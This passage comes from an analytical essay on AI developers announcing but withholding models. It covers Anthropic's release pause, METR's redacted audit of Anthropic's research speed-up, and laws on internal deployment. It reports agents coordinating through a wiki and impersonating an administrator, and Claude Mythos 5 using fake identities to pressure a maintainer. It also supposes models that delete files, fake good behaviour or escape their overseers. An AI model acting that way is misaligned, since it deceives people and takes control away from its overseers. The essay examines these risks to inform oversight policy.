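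The pause may still have brought Anthropic some credit, though more for restraint than for ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. If Amodei is right, a developer can attract recruits by announcing that it is withholding a model, whatever the model can do.

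Anthropic had particular reason to want such credit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its listing. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision.

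Amodei called the delays from the pause costly, but the reports give no figure. The training delay seems to have slowed research only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He expects a larger effect from a separate experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. He estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

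### What did the share price show?

Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day of Amodei's essay, but they had been moving sharply since the listing.

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Closed just over $97, 17% above the offer price | First day of trading |
| 20 November | Fell more than 10% | Fall in AI shares generally |
| 27 November | Rose 10.98%, to about $92 | Nasdaq Composite up 2.31% |
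| 30 November, opening | Rose about 7% | Amodei's essay; rumours about revenue and encryption |
| 30 November, close | Up 15.86%, at about $106 | Nasdaq Composite up 1.45% |
| 3 December | Record of $123.18 during the day | News about cryptography |

The first two rows come from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) and Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) covers 27 November, and its *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives the close on 30 November.

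Investors had other reasons to buy on 30 November. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), published 17 minutes after trading began, doesn't mention the pause. It attributes the rise to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and to an analyst's forecast that annual recurring revenue would grow about 10% that month, from $81 billion at the end of October. Nolan also describes weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough against encryption. If those rumours raised the share price, investors were rewarding the company for work with a model they couldn't use, which would support the idea that companies get credit for unreleased models. But nobody can separate the effect of those rumours from that of the revenue forecast.

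The market's rise explains part of the gain. If Anthropic's shares usually moved twice as much as the Nasdaq Composite, they would have gained about 3% that day, leaving 13 percentage points to explain. Economists normally estimate such a ratio from months of prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days and had moved by more than 10% on at least three of them.

Even without other news, the share price could hardly have shown the cost of a short pause in releases. If a six-week pause cost Anthropic all its sales in that time, which is an unrealistic extreme, the loss would be about $9 billion at October's rate, or less than 1% of the company's value on 27 November. A 1% fall would be undetectable among daily movements of 10% or more. Investors would react strongly only if they took the pause as a sign of a longer-lasting problem, such as safeguards that might never be good enough.

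We can conclude only that the pause didn't outweigh the day's good news. It could still have reduced the shares' gain by several percentage points. If everything else would have lifted them by 20%, for example, a rise of 16% means that the pause took away four points. The pause could also have helped the shares, if investors thought that stronger safeguards made a disaster or a government ban less likely.

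Anthropic's shares set a record three days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). By then investors were weighing official statements about advances in cryptography, so the rise is no better evidence about the pause.

Anthropic's need for money was also unusually low. On 20 November Dina put its total raise at $119.5 billion. A company with that much new cash can afford to miss a few weeks of sales, even if it gets no credit for its unreleased models. The pause may therefore be better evidence of the effect of cash than of the effect of credit. A much harder test of credit would be a pause that ran for several quarters, cut into revenue and lasted until Anthropic had to raise money again.

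### Developers with a rich parent

Developers that can draw on a parent company's profits should feel less pressure to release if much of that pressure comes from outside investors' money. Interviewees made this point to Field and colleagues, and Big Technology describes the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX as insensitive to profit. Alphabet, Google's parent, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, more than Anthropic raised from its listing.

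Suppose, in the original example, that a parent company pays all of Halden's bills, so that financing value is zero whatever Halden does. Release is then worth 5 + 2 − 9, a loss of 2. Announcing H4 without releasing it brings 1.5 in hiring value, and silence brings nothing. Halden would therefore announce H4 to attract researchers but not release it. In this case the announcement doesn't weaken the pressure to release, because there was none.

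Meta's history doesn't fit the prediction. The company could easily have afforded to withhold its Llama models, but for years it released them as files that anyone could download, usually without charge. Its managers wanted outside programmers to build on Meta's technology, and they didn't need to make a profit from access. A rich parent company makes it easier to give a model away as well as to withhold it.

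For a time, Google behaved much more as the example predicts. It announced LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021 and showed examples of what it could do. In 2022 it let a limited number of people try restricted versions. It worried that the model would produce false or offensive answers under Google's name, and it did not urgently need the revenue. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers were treating it as a threat to the search engine that earned most of the company's money.

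Suppose releasing H4 would protect 6 of the parent's profits from a competitor. Release is then worth 4 instead of −2, which is more than either announcing the model or staying silent would be worth. Google opened Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, to the public in March 2023, starting with a waiting list in the United States and Britain. That was 22 months after it announced LaMDA and less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

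## What do outsiders lose when they hear about a model but cannot test it?

Outsiders who only hear about a model lose most of their chance to find its faults. They also find it harder to tell how fast AI is advancing, because companies use the newest models internally before anyone else does. The public still learns more from an announcement than from silence, mainly about what the model can do at its best.

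| | Silence | Announcement only | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Unknown, apart from leaks | Successes the developer chose to publish | Everyday performance on tasks that strangers choose |
| Failures | Only those that do visible damage outside the company | Those the developer found and decided to mention | Those that users run into, including rare ones |
| Misuse | Little or nothing | What the developer thinks criminals could do | What criminals actually do, after some harm has begun |

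Suppose Halden's H4 deletes files without permission once in every 100,000 requests. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of showing this at all. If customers sent H4 10 million requests a day, it would happen about 100 times a day, and some customers would complain in public. Even if a fault never appears in 1,000 trials, its true rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 30,000 failures a day at that volume.

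A longer benchmark would reveal only the faults that its tasks can trigger. Users give muddled instructions, work with obscure software and deliberately try to make the model misbehave. If H4 gives dangerous advice only after hours of conversation with a distressed teenager, Halden won't find out from a programming test, however many times it repeats the test.

When developers do not disclose a failure, the public may learn of it only because the model has reached someone else's computers. Even frequent, accurate announcements can leave out what outsiders most need to know. In May 2026, OpenAI agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board to work on tasks together, and one of them imitated an administrator's username. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public heard of it in early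 September. In the meantime, OpenAI had published Astra's ten proofs.

First accounts of a failure can also be incomplete. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an August investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the Hugging Face break-in was much worse than the first announcements had implied. They campaign against building superintelligence, so they have a reason to stress this, but OpenAI had far more control over the first account than over METR's.

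### The case against delaying release

The AI Futures Project argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that delaying a model's release, even for safety, can do harm if the developer goes on using the model internally.

The argument begins with AI doing research inside a company. Suppose Halden has H4 do most of the work of building H5. If H4 has acquired goals that nobody intended, or secretly serves a few managers, it could pass those goals or that loyalty on to H5. A safety test just before H5's release would come too late to prevent this, and H5 might be capable enough to fake good behaviour.

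According to the essay, probably nobody could keep a dangerous H5 off the market for long, because it would be extremely useful and competitors would be close behind. H5 might also escape, be stolen, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. The best time to intervene is therefore before Halden lets H4 do the research.

A wide gap between internal and public models leaves society unprepared. If Halden's staff use H4 for a year while everyone else has H3, legislators and journalists will judge AI by H3. Safety researchers elsewhere will study the wrong model and work without H4's help. Halden's managers will also have abilities that nobody else has. The essay describes this as a danger even if H4 does exactly what they want.

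It argues that developers shouldn't delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it favors release before companies use them in their own research. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The conclusion depends on internal work continuing at full speed during the delay, which doesn't always happen. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, it also paused internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements. In November, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model. According to the essay, delaying release could be a useful first step towards delaying internal use, but people who favour a delay for this reason should say so.

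Misuse is a more direct objection, because release gives H4 to criminals on the same day as everyone else. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, suggest using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and repair flaws. The AI Futures Project agrees that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term. It is less sure about the effect over several years, because society learns from frequent small releases and may be unprepared for a sudden large one. It considers always keeping the models available to the public well behind those the defenders use, but thinks this would take great discipline and a lot of money.

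The danger also varies by field. According to the essay, attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse risky biology requests without much harm to defenders. In computer security, attackers and defenders often make the same requests.

Release would also speed up Tarn's research, the drawback to which the essay gives the most weight. Dangerous models might then arrive sooner, and Halden would have a smaller lead to use for safety work. Halden could block requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, but that might also stop outside safety researchers, who are among the main people the essay argues should have the model.

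The case for early release is stronger when a model's main danger is what it might build than when it is what a stranger might ask it to do. Mythos raised both concerns, so people who shared the same fears could disagree about releasing it.

### Can a few testers stand in for the public?

Gated access lets outsiders find some failures without a general release. If thirty firms each sent H4 1,000 requests a day for a month, they would send 900,000 in all and could expect to see the file-deleting fault about nine times. They would still miss faults that don't occur in their kind of work, and their contracts might stop them from publishing what they found.

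Government testers have caught serious misbehaviour by testing models directly. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. No benchmark score would have revealed this behaviour, but the test also shows that testers may expose other people to the risks they are investigating.

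Evaluators can learn more if developers give them internal access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a report in May 2026. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as explaining that each company got a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, so the evaluators learned much more than the public did.

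### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's most detailed work of this kind examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal records on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The work was closer to an audit than a test. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

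In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the improvement was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

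The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

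Outsiders who saw only released models could easily have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could argue that Mythos was a single jump and progress was otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. If METR's central estimate is right, a four-month delay in release now leaves the public as far behind as an eight-month delay did before October 2025.

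Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

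That reason is believable, and it means the problem will recur, because the best evidence of how fast a company is advancing is often also the most useful to its competitors. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for example, it attributed the model's gains to human research rather than AI, but admitted in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

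Readers therefore have to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One planned check was of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic stopped that check before METR had reached any conclusion.

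Trust would matter less if evaluators had agreed methods. When an accountant approves a company's books, investors know roughly which rules the accountant applied. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could verify. Other experts therefore find it hard to correct an expert's verdict when they can't see the evidence. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

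### Warning or noise?

A boastful announcement can still be a useful warning. When Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview in April 2026, software companies learned that a model could write working attacks, and the AI Security Institute's tests supported the claim. If Anthropic had kept quiet, many of these companies might not have started preparing until a similar model went on sale.

Too many warnings make each one less useful. Suppose a government spends 1 unit of money to prepare for a dangerous model, and preparing prevents 8 units of damage if the danger is real. If Halden gives two warnings a year and one is true, preparing for each warning prevents 4 units of damage on average, so the government should act on both. If Halden gives ten and one is true, the average falls to 0.8 units, and the government should ignore them all, including the true one.

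The response to METR's assessment suggests that people were already discounting what developers told them. Mowshowitz writes that the assessment persuaded many readers to expect faster progress, although OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Some readers may have changed their minds because METR published new figures, not because they trusted it more than the companies, but the companies' warnings alone had evidently not persuaded them.

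Developers don't always exaggerate, so outsiders would be wrong to discount everything they say. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. There it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

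The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

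On balance, an announcement is better than silence for people who can check its claims or find someone who has. But announcements make a poor warning system, because the developer chooses what to announce and when. A regular report that answered the same questions each time would be harder to use as advertising, and a missing answer would be easier to notice.

### What the law requires for internal models

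Three laws partly make up for this loss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a code of practice fills in the details. The comparison below draws on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

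| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of these duties | January 2026 | Start of 2027 | August 2025 |
| What officials receive about internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every quarter | Much the same | A general description of the developer's safety process |
| When a detailed report on a model is due | Before outsiders get the model | Before outsiders get the model | When the model goes on the market |
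| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report even if the model is never released |

Both American laws also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Halden could call its use of H4 an experiment and expand it a little every week without reaching a clear point at which it must do the review.

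Officials also have few ways to check what they receive. The quarterly documents are summaries that leave out the underlying test results. New York will require developers to register every two years, but this will identify only the companies, not their models. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees who deal with serious safety risks if they report concerns.

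The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to a model that stays inside the company. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that speeding up commercial AI development wouldn't qualify for this exemption. But the duties for general-purpose models such as H4 begin when a developer places the model on the market. Recital 97, which helps interpret the Act, says that building a model into one's own system can count as placing it on the market. It excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act doesn't settle whether using H4 to build H5 is essential to a product.

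These laws require more of a company that releases a model than of one that only announces it. If Halden announces H4 and keeps it, it can publish whichever scores it likes. Once it gives paying customers access, even if they are only thirty banks, California requires a public report on H4's risks and on outside evaluators' role in testing it. The AI Futures Project worries that such rules delay release while doing little about internal use. A report would cost little compared with the sales at stake, so the requirement probably wouldn't change Halden's decision. But if Halden kept H4, the public would have a standard report on H3 and only Halden's own publicity about H4.

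### What the new proposals would add

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer about their internal models. Developers would state how a model is related to those on sale, how it scores on a few tests of software and research work, and what share of internal computing it uses. They could report the test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would also disclose how long the model works without human direction, which of its changes to the training process a person reviews, whether staff have tried to make it deceive its monitors, who can use it, and which uses the company forbids.

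The answers would reveal much more about failures than a benchmark preview does, because they would include results on misbehaviour as well as ability. Publishing them could also make competition worse. If Halden disclosed that H4 was taking over most of its internal computing, Tarn might hurry to automate its own research. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence.

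The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a far more radical proposal, in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that under the plan, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments, so evaluators would no longer have to ask others to trust them. Developers would also lose the secrets that give them a lead, so the plan depends on an agreement that stops them from using one another's methods to race ahead.

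Sharing secrets in confidence is a much smaller step, and a committee of the British parliament is now asking Anthropic to take it. On 27 November 2026 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company about the material missing from METR's assessment. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a commercial reason for not publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
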